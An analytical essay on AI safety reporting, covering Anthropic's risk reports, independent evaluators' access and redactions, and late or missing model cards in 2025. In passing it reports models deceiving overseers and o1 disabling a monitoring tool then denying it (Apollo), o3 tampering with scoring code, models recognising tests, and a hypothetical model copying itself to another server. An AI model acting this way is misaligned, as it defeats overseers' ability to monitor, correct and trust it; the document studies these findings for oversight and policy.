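Zvi, who often criticises such documents, was sceptical of the periodic reports at first but came to support them after reading the August edition. He found that Anthropic had revealed a lot of new information that it didn't have to disclose, some of it alarming. He praised Anthropic on the condition that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

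That condition is close to one of two concerns in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. GovAI worries that Anthropic is reporting on itself, and that other companies may respond to the new policy by weakening their own commitments.

An episode in the August report lends some support to the first concern. Classifiers that block help with biological weapons were the main safeguard in the ASL-3 report of May 2025, and the February 2026 report listed them among the current protections. But, as The Next Web reported, they did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026, a total of 133 million chats. During that time, an important part of Anthropic's public safeguards argument was untrue for a large group of users. Even a careful reading of the 25-page ASL-3 report would not have revealed this, because the error was in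 the facts rather than the reasoning.

Anthropic disclosed the problem itself, in a report its own policy required, and revised its February assessment. A company that wanted only to look good would have had little reason to do that. The episode supports both sides, because periodic reports can bring mistakes to light, but the public learns about them only after the company has found them and chosen to disclose them.

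Outside reviewers could help, but Anthropic is required to have a full review only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is too heavily redacted for a reader to judge the conclusions. Anthropic's officers, its board or the trust can decide that a report is too heavily redacted, but Anthropic determines whether a model is highly capable. That term has also been hard to define. Under the current definition, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. A model that enormously sped up research through automation would not meet the second test if other factors kept the overall pace of progress level. Anthropic has sought reviews without waiting for these conditions, including METR's review of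 the August misalignment section. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that this review relied entirely on the internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

GovAI's second concern is that Anthropic gave up earlier commitments. GovAI recounts that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.2 still required it to restrict a model if it couldn't make the safeguards case. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it makes no unconditional promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set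 the pace and the world could end up less safe. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its relevant competitors have strong protections that it has not yet matched.

The change had precedents. A footnote in version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones, and OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has a similar clause. Version 3.0 went further by making competition part of the policy's design instead of grounds for an exception. Companies that want looser commitments can now cite Anthropic, which started the practice of making such commitments, without having to copy its 186-page reports. GovAI notes that such frameworks have served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so a weaker policy from Anthropic could affect legislation as well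 as other companies.

The weaker promises may also have made the reports more candid. Under the 2024 policy, a finding that safeguards were inadequate would have forced Anthropic to restrict its product, which gave the staff writing the report a reason to avoid that finding. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic can publish a high risk rating and continue, provided it explains why. This makes it easier to be honest about a risk, because a high rating doesn't automatically lead to restrictions. If the explanation depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the trust must approve the report. Anthropic's willingness to move its rating from "very low" to "low" is encouraging, but it hasn't yet published a "high" rating, so its response to one is untested.

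## Independent evaluators' own reports and what they say about access

An independent evaluator is a public or private body outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety case. Its findings can reach the public in three ways. The developer may summarise the evaluator's tests in a system card, the evaluator may publish its own report on them, or the evaluator may publish its opinion of the developer's safety case.

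Suppose a nonprofit called Fenwick tests a model called Larkspur 2 for ten days and finds that it tried to copy itself to another server in 6 of 40 runs. In the system card, the developer might say that an outside group had tested the model for autonomy and raised no serious concerns. In its own report, Fenwick might give the 6 in 40 figure and add that it had an early version of the model and lost two of its ten days to a faulty connection. For a review, Fenwick might run no tests and instead read the developer's argument that copying is harmless because staff would notice, then point out that nobody had checked how often they do.

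### Who writes, who edits and who publishes

Larkspur's bland sentence and Fenwick's worrying figure come from the same 40 runs, so knowing who the tester was helps a reader fairly little compared with knowing who wrote the account, who could change it, and who could block its publication.

A right to block publication distorts the record even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 tests and find a serious problem in 20 of them, and companies block 15 of those 20 reports but none of the others. The public sees 85 reports, of which five, about 6%, describe a serious problem, and nobody could work out from them that the true figure is 20%. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may also soften a finding without being asked.

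According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the team that tested GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023, now METR, worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to affect a release, and METR did not want the work called an audit.

Company summaries are still the most common form. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that system cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in the abstract, with few details of method. Google DeepMind often refers to outside testing without naming the testers. (Several contributors to the paper work for METR or Apollo Research, so they have an interest in evaluators getting more access.)

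A developer's summary of an outside evaluation can still be candid. Anthropic disclosed in its May 2025 Claude 4 system card that Apollo had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic thought that later training had largely fixed the problem. But readers learned of Apollo's advice only because Anthropic chose to publish it, and they had to rely on Anthropic's claim that the final version was better.

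### The joint US and UK government reports

In late 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes published two joint reports on models they had tested before release with the developers' agreement.

The report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out on 19 November, four weeks after the model. The institutes tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, as well as its safeguards. The US institute tried jailbreaks that were already public, and they worked in most cases. This result applies only to the safeguards built into the tested version, not to any monitoring Anthropic did around its product.

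The o1 report followed on 18 December, 13 days after OpenAI released the model. o1 solved 45% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best other model the US institute had tested. OpenAI had rated o1 Low for hacking. The two findings are compatible, because OpenAI compared o1 with a fixed threshold while the institute compared it with other models. Still, readers of OpenAI's rating alone would not have learned that o1 did better than the others.

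The institutes called their findings preliminary, said they had limited time and resources, and warned readers not to take the results as a judgement that either model was safe. Each report came out after the model it covered had been released.

Governments have some advantages as evaluators. They don't need a developer's money, and Brundage and colleagues cite the government tests as examples of deeper access than most outsiders get. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can do most of the testing, because agencies struggle to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep up with AI development. They would have private evaluators do most of it, with governments setting standards and punishing negligence.

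### METR's reports on OpenAI's models

METR's 2024 and 2025 reports on OpenAI's models show how much access can change in a year. METR tested GPT-4o after its text launch, using 77 tasks that required the model to act by itself over many steps. The model did about as well as people who had 30 minutes per task.

In February 2025, METR had access to an earlier version of GPT-4.5 for about a week before the model was released. METR estimated a time horizon of around 30 minutes, meaning that the model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long.

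METR had access to o3 for three weeks that April and estimated its time horizon at about an hour and a half. It also found that o3 cheated in 1% to 2% of its attempts, for instance by tampering with the code that scored its work. The estimate depends on whether the evaluator counts those attempts as successes or failures, which makes it harder to interpret.

METR had about four weeks to evaluate GPT-5, which was released on 7 August 2025. It estimated a time horizon of roughly two hours and 17 minutes and concluded that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on its own. According to Lucas Sato of METR, the version it tested was gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before answering.

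This time, METR could also read the model's reasoning, which helped it assess whether the model was deliberately doing badly, a question no score can settle. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the reasoning helped it judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be holding back strategically, and detected many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions meant to establish whether METR's measurements could be misleading. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident, though METR had limited means of checking them.

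METR disclosed that, as a condition of the better access, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. None of the other reports on METR's website at the time had this condition. Sato listed the redactions: details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone, and thought this kind of review was reasonable for a public report that was not meant to provide robust formal oversight.

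That is a fair defence of the GPT-5 report, but it also limits what the report can do. If the interim report had contained alarming findings, OpenAI would have had six days to act on them before the launch, and METR would have needed OpenAI's approval to tell the public.

### Apollo Research and the hidden reasoning

Apollo looks for deception, so its work depends even more on seeing a model's reasoning. For a December 2024 paper, Apollo gave six models a goal and put them in situations where deceiving their overseers would help them reach it. Five of the models deceived their overseers at least some of the time. When asked follow-up questions, o1 kept up its deception more than 85% of the time.

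Apollo could read the other models' written reasoning but not o1's, which was hidden. It could see, for example, that o1 had switched off a monitoring tool and then denied it, but it had much less evidence about whether o1 had planned this or had made a mistake and then given a false excuse.

By September 2025, Apollo had access to the reasoning of OpenAI's models for a study of training meant to reduce covert actions. The training cut the rate of these actions by o3 from about 13% to 0.4%. The reasoning showed that the models sometimes recognised they were being tested, so the drop is a less clear success than it looks. OpenAI staff helped design and write the study, so it is more a joint research paper than an independent evaluation.

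### What an access statement tells the reader

An **access statement** is an evaluator's account of what it could see and test, for how long, and who could edit its report. It matters most when the findings are reassuring. If a tester with a day's access gets a model to write working malware, the short time hardly matters, but if the tester fails, the reader needs to know whether another month, or a version that refuses less, might have changed the result.

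Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access:

- **Black-box:** the tester sends prompts and reads the answers.
- **Gray-box:** the tester also sees part of how the system works, such as its written reasoning.
- **White-box:** the tester can also examine the model's architecture, weights and internal activity.
- **Outside-the-box:** the tester gets material from around the model, such as training data, internal documents or a version with fewer safeguards.

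At the start of 2026, most evaluators had only black-box access, often through the same service ordinary customers used. Early access rarely began more than a few weeks before launch.

The label doesn't capture everything that can go wrong. Brundage and colleagues describe bugs that appear only after hours of testing, and tight limits on how many requests a tester may send. Companies have updated a model halfway through an evaluation, or switched to a weaker one without notice when their servers were busy. They often won't promise not to train on the evaluator's questions, and such training could spoil the test for the next model. An evaluator could truthfully report two weeks of access but have had only a few days of useful testing.

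METR's staff have contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025). The terms of these evaluations still vary widely, even between reports by the same evaluator.

| METR's work | Testing time | Model version | Model's reasoning | Internal information | Company's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
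| GPT-5 report, August 2025 | About four weeks | gpt-5-thinking, before release | Yes | Answers to the assurance checklist | OpenAI had to approve it; redactions did not affect the conclusions |
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Four-week assessment period | Internal models at four companies | Yes | Non-public evidence about how companies control AI agents | Companies approved the use of their non-public evidence, but could not edit |
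| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | No testing | None | No | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact; it did neither |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of access, no testing | Records of unreleased models | No | Extensive data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact evidence, and removed most of the best |

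The Frontier Risk Report used a different arrangement from the others. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and examine non-public evidence to see whether AI agents working inside the companies might deliberately cause harm. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report, according to METR's posts collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR adds in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. This is useful because readers can tell whether a redaction matters.

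### Reviews of Anthropic's safety arguments

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments several times. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits. They count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at the lowest level, which they consider the peak of current practice. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. METR did not expect its methods at the time to hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

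The reviews became more critical in 2026. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low, but did not think Anthropic had shown this.

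Much of the problem was Anthropic's survey of how its employees used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. METR's own earlier research had also found that people give badly calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". Anthropic's argument also focused on full automation, ignoring the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before replacing the researchers.

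METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It published both its original review and a version updated to reflect Anthropic's planned corrections, and told readers to rely on the original. Readers of an ordinary system card would be unlikely to have learned that the conclusion was right but the argument for it was bad. This matters because the same argument could give the wrong answer for a more capable model.

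METR had very different access for its two reviews of the August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal report for the October review, which covered misalignment, and they call that review relatively lightweight. Anthropic's feedback led to small wording changes and clarifications but did not change the conclusions.

Reviewers in this position can find gaps in a company's reasoning, but they depend on the company for the facts. For example, they could not have discovered that Anthropic's weapons filters were off for its contractors if Anthropic had not written it down. Anthropic did not use its veto, so the veto is no reason to doubt what the reviewers wrote, but it would be if Anthropic had blocked other reviews.

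For the November review, which covered automated research, METR had far more information. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

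The disagreement was about how close Anthropic was to doubling the speed of AI progress, the warning sign in its policy. Anthropic wrote in its public report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

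Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but it omitted how close the company was to the threshold. Only someone who had read both the public and private versions could have noticed the omission, which is a strong argument for letting evaluators see the private version.

### A verdict without most of the evidence

On the same day, METR published its own longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR also thought, with substantial uncertainty, that AI had caused most of the increase.

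Readers can check only part of this. The public evidence includes a combined score from many benchmarks, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Interpreting the published numbers therefore takes a lot of judgement, and Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative in making that judgement.

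METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic controlled the evidence, as Brinsa points out. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help other developers speed up. This is a serious concern, since the study was about the danger of AI research going too fast, and publishing Anthropic's methods could make that worse. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in withholding the details, which are valuable to competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators should say whether a company's redactions are reasonable. METR reported Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

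Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued against such reliance in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so auditors have no settled standards to apply. She concludes that outside investigators should work like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can reach their own view. Publishing would also let competitors learn from one another's safety practices, let outside scientists help set standards, and let people tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. By this test, the November assessment did much worse than METR's earlier investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, which Cotra offered as a good example.

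In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) went further than METR's review, concluding from the published evidence that the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration in Anthropic's policy appears already to have been crossed. Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Anthropic had said in a stock-market filing that same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

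### New terms in October 2026

Anthropic and METR had both set out new terms shortly before these studies appeared. METR's approach to risk assessment, published on 14 October, lets the company redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that the company did so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This deals fairly well with hidden edits, but it can't protect readers from a blocked report unless the evaluator may also reveal that the report existed.

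A day later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It said evaluators need to be experts in how tests can go wrong and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic had recently signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

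Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed on their terms before the announcement and did not have this level of access. They expected the terms for later work to be different.

### Whether outside reports can make up for thin company reports

Independent evaluators can publish information that a company has little reason to volunteer. METR's work has given the public an estimate of GPT-5's abilities and a list of faults in Anthropic's survey, and it revealed how close Anthropic had privately thought it was to its own threshold. Outside reports can also cover companies that say little themselves. Google, which often leaves its outside testers unnamed, let METR test its internal models for the Frontier Risk Report and publish the results.

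Every one of these reports required a company's consent. A developer that publishes little because it has something to hide would also be the least likely to invite METR to evaluate it. Outside reports therefore add most where companies are already fairly open, and evaluators can review a safety argument only if the company has written one. Brundage and colleagues found that participation was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, and that evaluators depended on goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

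METR is better protected from financial pressure than most evaluators. It is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, though AI companies do give it model access and computing credits. Arthur Andersen, by contrast, had good reason to keep Enron happy, because Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. METR has no such fees to lose, but a company could still stop its work by refusing it access to the next model.

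The evaluator's record suggests that this pressure has not silenced it. In May 2026 it told Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access. This is encouraging, but it involves only one evaluator and one developer. It is weak evidence about companies that react badly to criticism, because they would probably have no published reviews to examine.

Some bodies, including Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, already have formal power to demand more scrutiny, but The Next Web reported that the Trust had not asked for an outside review of a risk report. In late November, the UK Parliament's business committee asked about the redactions in METR's assessment. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard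 for others to verify METR's work".

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was willing to accept the redactions if there would otherwise be no report. But he also endorsed journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let lawmakers see the full evidence without the company's permission.

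## Late and missing reports in 2025

Outside evaluators cover few models, so most people who want to know about a new model's risks have to rely on the developer's own document. In 2025, developers released several leading models weeks before publishing this document, and for some models they published none.

### Counting the days

A report's lag is a simple subtraction:

lag = date the safety document came out − date the public could first use the model

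A lag of zero means the model and its document came out together, and a negative lag means the document came first. Choosing the dates is the hard part, because developers often release a model in stages and revise its documents afterwards.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card was late or early depending on which date counts as the model's release. Google's launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, announced an "experimental" version on 25 March 2025, available that day to developers in Google AI Studio and to paying subscribers in the Gemini app. Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April and had added the results of its dangerous-capability tests by 9 May. *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models* (Doshi, 2025) declared the model generally available on 17 June and pointed readers to a technical report.

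| Counting from | First card, 16 April | Dangerous-capability results, by 9 May | Technical report, 17 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental release, 25 March | 22 days late | Up to 45 days late | 84 days late |
| General availability, 17 June | 62 days early | At least 39 days early | Same day |

The March date is the better one to count from, because calling a model experimental doesn't change what a user can get out of it. Little changed on 17 June, when the Pro model became generally available. Doshi mentions that Snap and other companies had already been using the latest versions in their products for weeks, and according to a Google developer post, also titled *Gemini 2.5*, the model released that day was identical to the 5 June preview.

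The second row of the table also mixes up versions. It lists the April card as 62 days early for the June version, which the card doesn't describe. Google ran the card's benchmark tests on the March model, which it had replaced by June.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers called the delay a "troubling breach of trust" in an open letter and asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

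Deep research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports, raises the same problem. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced its release to Pro subscribers on 2 February, and OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) came out 23 days later, on 25 February. Willison (2025), in *Deep research System Card*, noted that OpenAI began offering the tool to Plus subscribers that same day. Pro cost $200 a month and Plus $20, so the card was on time for most paying customers, but Pro subscribers had been able to use deep research for three weeks without one.

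Missing reports are harder to count than late ones, because a report that seems to be missing may only be late. xAI's Grok 4, for example, had no report in mid-July 2025 but had one by late August. If a model still has no report, we know only that the delay is at least the number of days since the model's release.

### Ten releases

The table counts from the first day on which people could sign up or pay for access, and includes releases that went well.

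| Model | Public release in 2025 | First safety document | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days |
| xAI Grok 3 | February | None by 17 July | More than four months, or missing |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 27 February | 27 February | None |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days |
| Meta Llama 4 | Early April | By 9 April | A few days at most |
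| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No separate card | Missing |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 16 April | 16 April | None |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | 22 May | None |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 7 August | 7 August | None |

(The Grok 4 launch was a livestream late on a Wednesday night, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). xAI marks the card "last updated", so 42 days is strictly an upper limit.)

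Half of these releases had a document immediately or within days, three more had one within six weeks, and two had none. I wouldn't use these proportions to estimate how often developers across the industry publish late or not at all, because these are the year's best-known cases and critics had drawn attention to many of them.

OpenAI published system cards on time for three of its five listed releases, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5, so it was able to publish a card on launch day. xAI published late or not at all for both of its listed releases. Meta published its Llama 4 card promptly, though critics found it too short.

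Late cards weren't new either. GPT-4o's came out 87 days after the model in 2024, a longer delay than for any of the three late cards in 2025, though OpenAI had at least summarised the model's ratings at launch. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, pointed out that Google's announcement of Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't mention safety.

### What people couldn't read in the meantime

Grok 4 is the clearest case in which a delay in publishing a safety report mattered. Soon after the launch, users noticed that the model sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said that it had investigated and changed the model's instructions. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who called the lack of a report "reckless." Marks wondered which tests xAI had run and whether they pointed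 to a need for more safeguards.

The public had access to Grok 4 for up to six weeks before xAI published its model card. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model answered 60% of a set of virology laboratory questions correctly through the developer interface and 71% on the web, compared with 22.1% for human experts. xAI named biology as its area of highest concern and had installed filters to block requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. During those weeks, the public had no card reporting these results or whether the filters were on.

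A late card can also describe a different product from the one people first used. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests in its tests, and that adding a refusal policy to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) had greatly reduced such answers. But according to the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company apparently added instructions against misuse to that prompt only in late August. If so, these results describe Grok 4 in August, and the July version, which a card published on 9 July would have had to cover, may have been considerably easier to misuse.

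Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off Google's early-warning alert for help with cyberattacks, though it was still below the dangerous level. This was probably the most important safety finding about the model, but Google left it out of the first model card and reported it only later.

### The developers' reasons

Google's first explanation was that the model was experimental and the card would come once it was stable. Doshi, a product director for Gemini, gave this reason to TechCrunch, according to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*. The reason has some merit, since Google was still changing the model, early users had been told to expect that, and a card for each trial version might be out of date within weeks.

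According to *Google Gemini's frenzied AI releases seem to sideline AI safety reports* (2025), Google also said it had already completed safety and adversarial testing. If the testing was complete, Google could have published the results with a note that the model might change. If it wasn't, the public was using a model that Google hadn't finished checking, which is worse.

The "experimental" label didn't account for every missing card. Gemini 2.0 Flash was past the experimental stage and still had no card in early April. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's list of these documents, also has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro and explains in a footnote that Google released it "as an experimental model only". If experimental models are exempt, a company can release a model publicly, keep it experimental until it is replaced, and never have to publish a card.

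Google's second explanation was that it would publish the fuller report "once per model family" after general availability. Kevin Bankston, who had criticised the missing card, objected that fine-tuned versions of a model can behave very differently from the original (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). One report per family might never cover those versions.

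Google's results partly support him. When it updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May, it repeated some of the hacking tests because the March version had set off the alert. The new version solved 13 of 28 medium-difficulty problems on one benchmark, up from 11, and 5 of 8 easy ones, down from 6. These changes are small and could easily be noise, but Google could only know that by testing again. It relied on its tests of the March version for weapons, automated research and deception. It did add the May version to the model card, so its practice was better than the phrase "once per model family" suggests.

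Bankston also suspected that Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests. I'm unsure whether he was right. In the April card, Google lists dangerous-capability tests among the checks it carried out before release, which is evidence against his suspicion. But in the May edition, Google writes that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach the dangerous levels. If Google relied on that reasoning, it may have launched Gemini 2.5 without waiting for the new model's results.

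OpenAI gave a different kind of reason for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson said that it "is not a frontier model, so there won’t be a separate system card", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). When OpenAI later extended the GPT-4.1 models from developers to ChatGPT, with a smaller version for free users, it added that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities or ways of interacting with the model, according to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

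On dangerous capabilities, this argument is stronger than critics allowed. Two days after GPT-4.1, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which beat it on many benchmarks. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* concludes that neither model reached the High threshold in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement. If these stronger models were below the threshold, GPT-4.1 probably was too. Kahn and Nolan point out that GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o, whose tests had shown some risks, and that nobody outside OpenAI could know whether it had crossed a threshold. The o3 results make this less worrying.

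The argument does not hold for a model's behavior, because a less capable model can be easier to misuse. In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI (2025) found GPT-4.5 weaker than o1 on most of its dangerous-capability tests. Yet on a standard set of jailbreaks, scored on the most effective attacks, GPT-4.5 got 0.34 for safety and o1 got 0.87. GPT-4.1 could likewise have been easier to misuse than o3.

The same card also contains the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model". OpenAI nevertheless published a full system card for GPT-4.5 on the day of release, with sections on tests by METR and Apollo Research, and rated the model Medium for weapons and persuasion. Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI used the same description as a reason not to publish a card for another model. It may have based the decision on some other difference between the models, such as GPT-4.5's size (it was the company's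 largest language model), but the spokesperson's statement doesn't mention one.

OpenAI said it had used the time before widening access to deep research to do more testing. It had also tested the tool before the first release, and it's sensible to limit access while testing continues. But it could have published its early results on 2 February and added to them later. It had something to share, since it gave Transformer's writer some information when asked about the safety testing.

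xAI offered no reason. It didn't answer Fortune's questions about whether a card for Grok 4 existed or would be released. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, denied that it had done no testing and said it had run dangerous-capability tests, but he gave no results. The August card bears him out to some extent, since it contains such tests, though outsiders still can't tell which of them xAI ran before 9 July.

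### Did competition shorten the testing?

OpenAI probably cut back its safety testing, though the evidence is second-hand and supports less than people tend to claim. TechCrunch cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI, under competitive pressure, had slashed the time and resources it gave its safety testers. The evidence about Google is vaguer. Transformer cites a Wired article describing a history of rushed product testing, after which several reviewers quit. Google's trust and safety teams then added new roles.

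The rest is informed opinion. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure on companies to be first had grown and that safety standards were slipping across the industry. Twelve former OpenAI employees argued in a proposed court filing that the incentives of a for-profit OpenAI might lead it to cut corners on safety.

METR's testing time, however, grew from about a week for GPT-4.5 to about four weeks for GPT-5. Testing time therefore doesn't seem to have shrunk everywhere, but a single outside group's access is a poor guide to how much time OpenAI's own testers had, which could still have fallen.

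I also can't find evidence that shorter tests led to later reports. OpenAI published the o3 card on time in the same month that the Financial Times reported the cuts. Google said it had finished its tests, but it still hadn't published a card. Competition may delay reports more directly, because a company in a hurry launches first and writes the report later. That seems plausible to me, but the public evidence doesn't establish it for any of the late cards in the table.

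### After the summer of 2025

The pattern of late and missing reports mostly didn't last for the biggest releases. Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and Willison found it among the launch materials that day. OpenAI also promptly documented a smaller release, GPT-5.1. It released the model on 12 November 2025, and *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) has the same date. Because GPT-5.1 updated GPT-5 and kept largely the same safeguards, OpenAI could have reused some of its reasoning about GPT-4.1, but it published an addendum instead.

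OpenAI was still publishing safety documents for new models and updates in 2026. Its *Deployment safety* page that year listed an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and another for an October update to GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers two voice models, is dated 8 July 2026 and says that they "will be" the default for ChatGPT's voice users, so OpenAI evidently wrote it for the launch.

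xAI improved too, though it's harder to say by how much. It published xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) by 19 September, a month after the Grok 4 card, and stated that it had evaluated the model before release. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November and describes a model that was already public, without saying since when. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) followed on 7 April 2026. Even if one or two of these were a little late, that is a big change from Grok 3.

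I don't know how much of the improvement was due to the criticism. The first legal duties to report began to apply in the EU in August 2025, so companies had another reason to publish their documents on time.

Google DeepMind's list gives only one date per model card, usually that of the latest update, which makes delays hard to measure. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gives 27 June 2025 and omits the card's first publication in April. A reader relying on the list alone would wrongly calculate a lag of 94 days from the experimental release, or 10 days from general availability. Printing the model's first release date and the card's first publication date at the top of every card would settle most disputes about delays.

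## How to tell whether reports became thinner

A report can come out on time and still tell readers very little, as critics said of Meta's Llama 4 card. People who call a safety document thin may mean that it is short, leaves out some kinds of harm, gives few details of the tests, or doesn't give readers enough to check the decision to release the model. A company can fix one of these faults while making another worse.

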